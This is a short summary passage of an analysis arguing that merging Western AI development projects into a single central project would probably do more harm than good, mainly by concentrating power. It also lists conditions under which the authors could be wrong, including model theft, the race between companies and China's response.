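They tentatively conclude that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that nobody should feel sure a merger would be good. They could be wrong about the harm if regulation fails to slow the race between companies, if only a central project could protect its models from theft, or if China couldn't speed up much in response. They could also be wrong if somebody designed a joint project that couldn't abuse its power, although they had not seen a convincing plan for one.
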